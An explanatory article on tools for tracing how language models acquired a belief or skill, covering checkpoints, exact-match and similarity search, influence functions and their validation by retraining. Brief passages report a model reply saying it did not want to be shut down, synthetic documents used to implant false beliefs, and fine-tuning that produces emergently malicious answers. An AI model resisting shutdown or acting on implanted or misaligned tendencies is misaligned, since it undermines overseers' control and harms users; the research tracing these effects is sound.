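# Visualisation tools for tracing how an AI system acquired a belief or skill

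## What does it mean to trace how an AI system learned something?

Tracing how an AI system learned something means finding out when a belief or skill appeared, where the system holds it, and which data or rewards produced it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which get nearly all their abilities from training on text. Researchers have built tools that show this history as curves, maps, graphs or lists of matching documents. These tools are of most practical use to auditors, meaning anyone inside or outside the developer who checks why a system behaves as it does. Tracing also has a scientific motive. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, while an account of a finished model covers one set of weights.

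Suppose a model, asked for the capital of the invented country of Veldria, answers Brannock, which is a market town. The capital is Maren, and this fact appears in plenty of the model's training text. An auditor wants to know what in the training produced the error despite this.

### How a language model learns

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights usually start out random. During training, the model predicts each next token in real text, and a formula computes the loss, which measures how far off the prediction was. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes the loss as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "Maren" a probability of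 0.5 after "The capital of Veldria is", and "Maren" is the next token, the loss on that token is about 0.7. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

The training program then calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss. The result is called the gradient, and changing the weights accordingly is a gradient update. Each update uses a whole batch of text, often thousands of sequences, so no update comes from one document alone. The usual update rules also have momentum, which means that each step carries over part of the previous steps, so a document keeps contributing to updates for dozens of steps after the model has processed it. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

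Language-model training usually has three phases. In pretraining, the model predicts enormous amounts of general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and checkpoints as well as the final weights. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text (midtraining), and then on 50 or 100 billion more to accustom them to long documents. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the updates make highly rewarded answers more likely. Between these last two phases, the Olmo 3 models are also trained on pairs of a better and a worse answer.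 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so a history that stops at the end of pretraining may stop too early.

A learning event is an identifiable step that changed the system. For the Brannock error, it might be a pretraining update on a batch that included a careless travel blog, or a fine-tuning update on a sample answer that named Brannock. It might also be a reward that the scoring procedure gave for a fluent, confident paragraph in which the model guessed Brannock. In a system with a separate memory, it could be the step when the program wrote the claim to that memory.

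Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched such events one update at a time. They resumed the training of earlier OLMo models from saved checkpoints, slipped passages about fictional entities into the batches (one concerned a government of Mars), and after each update measured ℓ, the log probability that the model gave to a key phrase from the passage. The value jumped after the batch with the passage, peaked within some tens of steps, and then sank. They expressed the fading as the share of the gain that survives t steps after the last peak:

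R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

R is 1 at the peak and 0 once the gain has disappeared. When the passage was repeated every hundred steps, the small gains accumulated faster than they faded, which is how the model acquired the fact. Verbatim repeats raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two probabilities were about the same. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a compatible pattern for invented facts in small models, whose accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

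The model probably didn't acquire the Brannock belief at a single moment. If it was trained on the claim two hundred times, the auditor is looking for many small changes, most of which partly faded.

### What counts as a belief or a skill

A belief here is a proposition that a system reliably treats as true, judged by its answers, actions or stored records. The word implies nothing about consciousness. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the standard view that knowledge is a belief that is true and especially well supported, so "knowledge" would be the wrong word for Brannock.

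It is hard to show that a model answers "reliably", because one wrong answer may be a slip. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural standard, under which a model believes a proposition if its answers consistently agree with it when asked directly, but acknowledges that question-answering gives only a narrow view of what a model believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used a wider range of questions. They asked 16 about each of 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether they could infer one hidden number per case, the degree of belief, from some of the responses and use it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, this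 method put the held-out responses in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. An auditor of a weak model may therefore find that its answers vary with the wording and that it has no stable belief to trace.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test for belief more strictly in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. Often the model passed all three tests, but results were mixed for blatant falsehoods. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified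 it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Whether that model holds the belief depends on the test, so any trace of how it acquired the belief also depends on which test is chosen.

The date when a model seems to have learned a fact also depends on the test. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the abilities to recall a fact and to recognise it emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that are missing from the model's most probable answer but appear when it samples several answers at random. "Brannock appeared at step 40,000" is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also says how it was measured.

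A skill is a task that a system performs reliably, as measured by a stated test. *How2Everything* (2026) scored models on writing step-by-step instructions at successive training checkpoints. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.06 early in pretraining, 1.59 at the end of pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training. A much larger Olmo 3 model reached 43.16. Most of the small model's gain came during midtraining, so an auditor could start there, but the scores don't identify which documents to examine.

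Overall loss is a poor substitute for a test of the specific belief or skill. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a model was trained on the same documents a hundred times. A standard measure of its prediction error fell and then levelled off, while its recall of the facts in them peaked within the first five passes and then collapsed.

### When, where and why

Once the auditor has a test, they can ask three questions about Brannock: when the belief appeared, where in the model it is held, and what caused it. People confuse these questions, but a tool that works well for one may not help with the others.

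To find when the model learned the belief, the auditor runs the test on successive checkpoints. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) did this in *LMEnt* every 20,000 steps for a model trained on Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of an interval and right at the end, and as forgotten in the reverse case. The model forgot some facts even in intervals where they appeared more than a thousand times, and learned some that appeared fewer than ten times. The model may therefore learn the Brannock belief, forget it and learn it again.

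A language model works in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, the model's internal activity. A feature is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a recognisable pattern, such as "this is a capital city". An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Trott describes heads that link an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to a neighbouring word that clarifies its meaning, such as "marinated". A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. To look for a concept, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that tries to detect the concept in the activity. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) warns that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A stronger test is to alter a component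 and see whether the model's answer changes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes use among its four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

A belief or skill may not be stored in one identifiable part of the model. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could not trace verbatim memory to specific weights, because it depended on the model's general language abilities. Even when researchers can locate a belief or skill, its location doesn't show what in training caused it. If disabling one circuit makes the model answer "Maren", the auditor has found what produces the error now, but still doesn't know how the circuit came to contain it.

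### Three kinds of evidence about causes

Resemblance is the easiest evidence to gather. The auditor searches the training text and finds, for example, a travel blog with the words "Brannock, the capital of Veldria". That blog may not have affected the model, and the search may have missed the text that did. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a search for the name "Buffalo Bills" tends to miss documents that call the football team "Buffalo" or just "the team". Searching for every alias also retrieves irrelevant text. With one such method, the share of retrieved passages that concerned the right subject fell to 27 per cent. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) raises a more serious problem, which is that text that never states a fact can still contain enough to teach it. A few hundred news reports that place Veldria's ministers at press conferences in Brannock might teach the model that Brannock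 is the capital, and a search for the claim itself would not find them.

Evidence from timing would be that the checkpoint at step 40,000 answers "Maren", the one at step 41,000 answers "Brannock", and the blog was in the batch at step 40,312. This is better evidence because it rules out documents the model had not yet seen. But at 2,048 sequences a batch, one of the sizes that Chang and colleagues used, the model took in about two million other sequences over the same thousand steps. Trott met the same weakness in his work on "lamb". Certain attention heads began to attend to the clarifying word just as the model got better at telling the meanings apart, but he did not treat the coincidence as proof. He and his co-author disabled the heads at each checkpoint, which reduced performance more than disabling random heads did but did not eliminate it.

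An auditor most wants evidence of counterfactual dependence, meaning that the model would not hold the belief if the blog had been left out of its training data. The developer can test this directly through counterfactual retraining, which means training again without the blog and checking whether the new model answers Maren. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so much of the field relies on estimates such as influence functions, formulas that approximate the effect of one example without a new run. The question of whether the belief depends on the blog is also ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues separate methods that imagine reshuffling the data and retraining from methods that hold the actual run fixed and ask how each example affected this particular model. The answers can differ because later data has more influence. A blog that appeared near the end of training may have been decisive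 in the actual run but hardly matter in a typical reshuffled one.

Training with a different random seed can change a model's behaviour even when the data stays the same, so one retrained model that answers Maren might be luck. The auditor therefore needs several runs with the blog and several without it. Copies can also mislead the auditor. If five hundred other pages copied the blog, removing only the original may change nothing, even though the claim, taken across all its copies, caused the error. It therefore makes sense to remove the original and all its copies together.

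### The records a trace needs

Hardly any of this is possible with the finished weights alone. The auditor needs:

- Checkpoints, close enough together to narrow down a change, and with the state of the update rule saved alongside, since momentum is part of what comes next. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of OLMo 2's midtraining from a published checkpoint that included this state. The rerun saved a new checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and every 200 steps in the reinforcement learning that followed.
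- The data and the order in which the model saw it. The same rerun used 576 data files in an order fixed by a published seed.
- Random seeds, for the starting weights, the shuffling and any sampled text. These are less of a guarantee than they sound. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that on common graphics hardware the same seed need not reproduce the same output, and treats the stored text itself as the audit trail.
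- Reward scores, together with the answers that earned them. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), comparisons of such scores helped to explain why the company's models kept mentioning goblins.
- Memory writes, if the system has a memory: what it stored, when, and from which source.

Few auditors have all of this. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints and data for every stage of Olmo 3, but when developers publish only the final weights, outsiders have little to examine beyond the finished model.

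### Weights and explicit stores

The last item on the list applies to a different kind of system, one that keeps its facts in a database. Suppose an assistant's database has an entry giving Brannock as the capital of Veldria, with the address of the travel blog and the date the entry was written. If the developer logged the write, the auditor can look up the entry's history, and a provenance graph can draw it as nodes and arrows running from source to entry. Weights have no such entries, because each update slightly changes a vast number of them in response to everything in the batch, and later updates change them again. The auditor therefore has to reconstruct their history by testing and inference.

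The log covers only what passes through the store. A language model usually decides what to write there and whether to consult it, and that model can also answer from its weights. The auditor might correct the database entry to Maren and still get the answer "Brannock" because the assistant didn't look it up.

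## Which training examples lie behind a belief?

If the assistant still answers "Brannock" from its weights, the auditor has to look for the source in the training data. They can search the data for the model's exact words, search it for passages with a similar meaning, or use the model's gradients to estimate how much each example influenced the answer. The influence estimate depends on the weights of the model under audit, whereas the searches only compare texts and would return the same documents for a model that had never seen any of them.

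### Exact matching

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of that model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, this means 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through to post-training. When a user turns the tool on in the Allen Institute's public chat interface, it works through five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't begin or end inside a word or run past the end of a sentence, and the program drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
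2. It discards common phrases. For each stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, then keeps the stretches with the smallest products. From an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages for each remaining stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines passages from the same document.
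5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. The program compares each document with the user's question and the whole answer, so a document on the same topic usually ranks above one that happens to share a phrase.

Reading the whole corpus for every search would be far too slow, so the developers built a sorted index beforehand. It lists every position in the corpus, in dictionary order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match beginning at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this order. The training text that shares the most opening words with it must be directly before or after that place, so the program compares only two entries.

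The product in the filtering step gets smaller as a stretch gets longer and its words get rarer. A ten-word phrase in which each word makes up one in a hundred words of the corpus has a product of 10⁻²⁰. A stretch of three names that each make up one in a hundred million words has a product of 10⁻²⁴, so it ranks ahead of the longer phrase. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest stretches, but the documents this retrieved were less relevant.

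The user sees the answer with the matching stretches highlighted, in stronger colours where the documents are more relevant. A side panel shows the documents. Clicking a highlight narrows the panel to the documents that contain it, and choosing a document shows which parts of the answer it matches. The user can also open a longer extract and, for most pretraining documents, find the address of the original web page.

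Search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average over 98 conversations. A human expert rated the documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. The developers then adjusted the settings using GPT-4o as the rater, since its ratings correlated fairly well with the expert's (0.73). GPT-4o, which was slightly stricter, gave the final version 1.82 and 1.50. The typical document is therefore somewhat relevant to the topic, but these ratings don't measure whether it affected the answer.

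Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents the tool finds as having caused the output, or as citations that support it. One of their own examples shows why the cause is hard to establish. When OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. The line works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model may have memorised it, but a model that had learned the general method would write the same thing.

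A match with "Brannock, the capital of Veldria" would establish that the training data contained the false claim. But a search for "Maren, the capital of Veldria" would find many more documents, and the model doesn't give that answer, so a match alone doesn't explain why the model answers Brannock. A failed search is even harder to interpret, because the data might contain "Veldria is governed from Brannock", which shares no long phrase with the model's answer.

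### Similarity search

Similarity search can find paraphrases. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for passages with similar meanings. It does the same for the auditor's query, and the program retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is how nearly two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

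*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for exploring OLMo 2 that includes such a search. The feature, called "Influence Tracing", compares the user's prompt with Dolma, an open training corpus for the OLMo models, and lists the most similar documents. Despite its name, it doesn't estimate influence, and the paper describes the results only as potential sources. For an auditor of the Brannock error, most of the results would probably be pages that correctly name Maren, because the prompt "What is the capital of Veldria?" doesn't mention Brannock.

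A much larger index accompanies Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues designed to be easier to interpret (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Before training it, they ran a program over the corpus to label the concepts in each passage. In the process, the program calculated an embedding for each of about 11 billion passages, and the team kept these for later searches. They compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 gigabytes.

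To check how the compression had affected retrieval, they used 1,000 passages from the index as queries. In 96.8 per cent of cases, the passage itself was among the top ten results. This shows that the index can find a passage known to be there, but not that the passages retrieved for one of Steerling's answers contributed to that answer. The embeddings also come from the labelling program, so two passages close together in the index may have had quite different effects on Steerling.

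### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes the question they address: if the training data contained one more copy of an example, how would the weights change, and with them the model's output? A formula gives an estimate without any retraining:

I = −∇L(train)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(test)

- L(test) is the loss on the answer under investigation, such as "Brannock" after "The capital of Veldria is". Its gradient, ∇L(test), has one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which that loss would change if the weight increased slightly.
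- ∇L(train) is the corresponding gradient for one training example. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, once H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average loss over all the training data curves. It has an entry for every pair of weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula assumes that training has ended at a point where the loss is as low as it can get nearby. If one example then counts slightly more, its gradient pushes the weights away from this point. The further they move, the more the loss on the rest of the data rises, and H describes how quickly it rises in each direction. For a small extra weight ε, the weights settle at a new point, −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train) away from the old one. Multiplying this shift by the test gradient gives the change in the test loss, which is ε times I. A negative score therefore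 means that the example makes "Brannock" more likely. (Some papers leave out the minus sign, so that supporting examples have positive scores.)

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the test gradient for "Brannock" is (1, 1). Example A, the travel blog, has the gradient (2, 0). Example B, a news report about a press conference in Brannock, has the gradient (0, 1). The simplest way to compare them is to multiply each gradient by the test gradient, weight by weight, and add the results. This gives A a score of 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 and B a score of 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the blog appears to matter more.

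Now suppose that H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss curves steeply along the first weight and gently along the second. The inverse has 0.25 and 2 on its diagonal, which turns the test gradient into (0.25, 2). The influence of A is −(2 × 0.25 + 0 × 2) = −0.5, and the influence of B is −(0 × 0.25 + 1 × 2) = −2. The news report now ranks first. The blog has the larger gradient, but it affects a weight that the other training data keeps almost fixed, while the report affects a weight that can change quite freely.

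H has four entries for a model with two weights, but it would have about 49 billion billion for a model with seven billion weights, far too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore use approximations. The best known is probably EK-FAC, which builds on an older method called K-FAC. K-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and constructs that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other summarising the gradients at its outputs. For a layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones together have about 34 million. EK-FAC then goes through the training data again to correct the estimated amount of curvature.

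Some methods need less computation. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. Gradient similarity ignores the curvature, as in the comparison that ranked the blog first.

Even with a good approximation of H, the auditor needs a gradient for every training example they want to score. Anthropic used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the influential examples changed with model size. One query was a reply in which a model said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top examples shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the top examples involved themes such as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. A small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence, but each example contributed very little. The top-ranked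 document for Brannock may therefore explain only a small part of the belief.

### What the auditor sees

An influence estimate gives every training example a score, and the auditor needs some way to read millions of them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Attributor*, noted that researchers had done little work on how to present these scores, and built an early interface for doing so. It runs in a computational notebook, where programmers mix code and its results. The user highlights the words to investigate, and the tool lists the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring training examples. The user can extend each list to ten and open any example in full. Next to the lists, the tool shows keywords from the examples and a histogram of the scores across all the training data.

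The histogram is useful for showing whether one document dominates or thousands contribute equally, since a list of top examples looks much the same either way. A second view shows the model's answer next to an alternative that the user supplies. An auditor could put "Brannock" on the left and "Maren" on the right, and see which documents support each.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate this view with a model they fine-tuned on news about disasters, which sometimes claimed that "directed-energy weapons" had caused the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii. In their scenario, a developer compares this answer with the true one, "dry weather". The top training example for the false answer is a social media post promoting the conspiracy theory, while most of the top examples for the true answer have little to do with Hawaii. The developer removes the post, adds reliable articles and fine-tunes the model again,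 and it then consistently gives accurate answers. The scenario shows how someone might use the tool, but it doesn't establish that the post caused the error, because the developer made two changes at once.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent open-source library that automates more of the underlying calculation. It can calculate the gradients for a training set once and save them, so each new question requires only one new gradient. For datasets too large for this, it can score the examples one after another without saving their gradients. It also handles behaviour that has no single correct wording. The user generates several answers, a judge model rates each one for the behaviour, and the library traces which training examples made the highly rated answers more likely.

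Bergson can also score individual tokens. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text about biosecurity and coloured tokens red if they seemed to improve its score on a biosecurity test, or blue if they seemed to reduce it. They then retrained the model without the most influential 10 per cent of tokens, and the loss on the test rose by 0.062. Removing the same number of random tokens raised it by 0.003. Few displays of influence come with a check like this, and without one an auditor can't tell whether the colours reflect real effects on the model.

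### Do the scores agree with retraining?

Bergson includes several methods and compares four of them with actual retraining. It fine-tunes GPT-2, a small and old language model, on Wikipedia text, then repeats the training 400 times to see how changes to the data affect the result. For each of 50 test passages, it checks whether the influence scores correctly predict which training runs do better or worse. A correlation of 1 means the predicted order was perfect, and 0 means the scores were useless.

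| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC repeats the training while saving enough information to calculate how each example affected every later step. This is feasible and almost exact for a small fine-tuning run. But an auditor tracing a belief from pretraining would have to repeat the pretraining, which normally only the developer could afford. SOURCE needs checkpoints from the run. An auditor with only the final weights has to use something like EK-FAC or TrackStar, whose scores are only slightly better than chance in this test.

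Part of the problem is that the formula's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and at that point the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedies, such as adding a constant to the diagonal of H, make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how models learn grammar, explains that influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response". This is roughly how the model would change if someone adjusted it for one example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values. The auditor instead wants to know what would have happened if the blog had never been in the data. An example's influence can also change during training, which a score from the final checkpoint doesn't show.

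The paper also warns that influence functions may miss redundant examples. Each copy of the travel blog might therefore have a low score, even if the copies together caused the belief. Exact matching can find these copies so the auditor can test them as a group.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are the ones an auditor would hope to find. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence they could find containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern and trained new models on the rest. They kept the cases that the original model got right and the new one got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They then checked how many of the removed sentences appeared among the ten most influential examples.

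The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten training examples contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, whereas a plain BM25 search found the pattern every time. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects. The best result for a model trained on Wikipedia was 26 per cent. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity did worst.

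With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top examples for facts mentioned only one of the two things. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such an example might mention Paris but not France. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent, and some examples fell into both categories. The researchers blame these partly on a standard adjustment that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight. An auditor investigating Brannock should therefore expect a list of sentences that mention the town but have nothing to do with capitals.

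Sindlinger and colleagues don't think all these examples are mistakes. Sentences that mention Paris on its own are much more common than sentences that link it to France, and they may well affect how readily the model answers "Paris". The retraining also showed that a model's knowledge of some facts depends little on the sentences that state them. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its data supported, and it still knew around 400 of them after the researchers removed the relevant sentences and retrained it. Some relevant sentences probably escaped the filter, since names take many forms. Even so, deleting every page that mentions both Brannock and Veldria might not remove the belief.

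BM25, a keyword search method, often does surprisingly well in these comparisons. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact. In their own experiment, it did worse than the influence methods on facts, but mainly because of how they set up the comparison. They ranked training examples by how much more each one supported the right answer than a wrong one, which leaves a keyword search little to match except the name of the answer. When they used only the right answer as the query, BM25 improved substantially.

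*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that avoids calculating a gradient for every training example. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains one to be more likely to produce the answer and the other to be less likely. It treats the examples whose loss differs most between the two copies as the most influential. The researchers tested this by training the original model for one step on the top examples and measuring how much the probability of the answer changed.

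For short factual texts, the single best document from BM25 changed the probability by 159 per cent, against 134 per cent for DABGO. With the top ten documents, the change was 78 per cent for DABGO and 57 per cent for BM25. TrackStar's figure was 8.9 per cent, barely above the 8.8 per cent for documents chosen at random. The test measures how an example would affect the model now, whereas the auditor wants to know how it affected the model during training. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model without the top examples for four literary passages. Removing DABGO's choices again had the largest effect, but so few passages provide only weak evidence.

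### Where retraining has confirmed the estimates

Influence estimates have worked better for explaining broad tendencies that come from fine-tuning. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data starts to behave harmfully in many other areas. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

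Choosing a test answer for this sort of query is difficult. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. They therefore replaced the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a feature inside the model, such as a direction that corresponds to "evil". The top results then concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

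Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned the model again. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions with EK-FAC on all four. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1 per cent, while one trained on a subset of the most influential examples scored about 10 per cent, so the full dataset's result had hidden how harmful some of the examples were.

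They also tried two shortcuts that don't use gradients. Vector Filter measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction. Projection Difference measures how much more strongly the example activates it than the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples and Projection Difference took 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence, not counting the time needed to approximate H. The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour under investigation, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, which looks nothing like "evil" text.

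On a real collection of conversations between people and an assistant, the simplest method, Vector Filter, worked best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of the data that Vector Filter ranked as safest produced the same 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. A developer who wants to clean a dataset may therefore not need an influence function. It is less clear whether these methods would help with a single false fact, such as "Brannock is the capital of Veldria", because the experiments concern general traits and the auditor would need a reliable feature for that fact.

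In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which every example was harmful. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and a judge model then rated about 45 per cent of its answers to other questions as misaligned. Next, they tried different ways of removing a fifth of the examples. For each, they retrained the model 12 times, varying the starting weights of the fine-tuned part and the order of the data to reduce the effect of chance.

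Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked as most influential reduced it to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. The researchers also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates text for harmfulness, but removing those it rated most harmful made no significant difference. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, which suggests that the computationally demanding approximation of H may add little in this setting.

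These results are more encouraging than the correlation of 0.26 in the Bergson test, but they don't contradict it. Removing a fifth of the dataset means removing 1,180 examples at once, and errors in the individual scores will partly cancel out over a group of that size. The scores can therefore be accurate enough to identify a harmful part of a dataset but not a particular harmful document. That is usually enough for someone cleaning up training data, but the auditor looking for the source of the Brannock error needs to identify a particular document.

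The scores also don't transfer well from one model to another. Paulo and colleagues used scores from Qwen and Llama models to filter the data for Olmo, which was generally less effective than using Olmo's own scores. On the career advice, the scores of different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor without access to a model's weights therefore can't rely on scores from a similar open model.

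Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some bad advice was more influential. The more influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the model's behaviour less than choosing them by influence. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for an explanation in individual tokens. They took a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice and measured how much the fine-tuning had raised the probability of each token in the training answers. The 5 per cent of tokens with the largest increases accounted for 32 per cent of the total increase. Medical terms were rare among the tokens with the largest increases, while words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were common.

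Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the same text, but ignored the loss on the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest scores. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 8.6 to 0.4 per cent, whereas ignoring a random 40 per cent of tokens left it at 8.0. The rate fell similarly in a Qwen model, although there the confident words scored highly largely because they were rare. They trained each model only once. The high-scoring tokens also had the most loss, so some of the improvement may simply come from training the model less on the bad advice.

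## Can the course of training be drawn as a path?

Influence scores rank training examples but don't show the training run as a whole. Some researchers draw the run as a path, where each point is the entire model at one checkpoint and a line joins the points in order. If the line turned sharply around step 40,000, an auditor of the Brannock error might suspect that something important happened there. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how the researcher made the drawing, because a flat picture of something with billions of dimensions leaves out a lot.

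### Principal component analysis

The usual way to draw training as a path is principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose a model has two weights, and at four checkpoints their values are (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3). Both weights change, but the points lie on a straight line, which PCA finds. One number per checkpoint, the distance along that line, is then enough to describe the whole run.

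With more weights, PCA finds the first component, which is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction with the most remaining spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Spread is measured as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the first component has 100 per cent of the variance. In a real run it has less, and a plot of the first two components is the flat view that keeps the most variance.

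The calculation uses only the positions of the points and no information about facts or skills, so someone still has to work out what, if anything, each component corresponds to.

### Weights or predictions

The researcher first has to choose the numbers that describe a checkpoint. The weights are the obvious choice, and they work well for following a single run. Schürholt and Borth (2020), in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, trained 250 copies each of two tiny image classifiers, varying only the random seed, and saved the weights after every epoch (one pass through the training data). When they grouped the checkpoints by distance, every checkpoint was grouped with the others from its own run. The distances also put 69 per cent of the epochs in the right order for one design, but 36 per cent for the other. Schürholt and Borth hoped that a bend in a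 run's path through the weight space would warn developers of a change in the incoming data, but they didn't test this.

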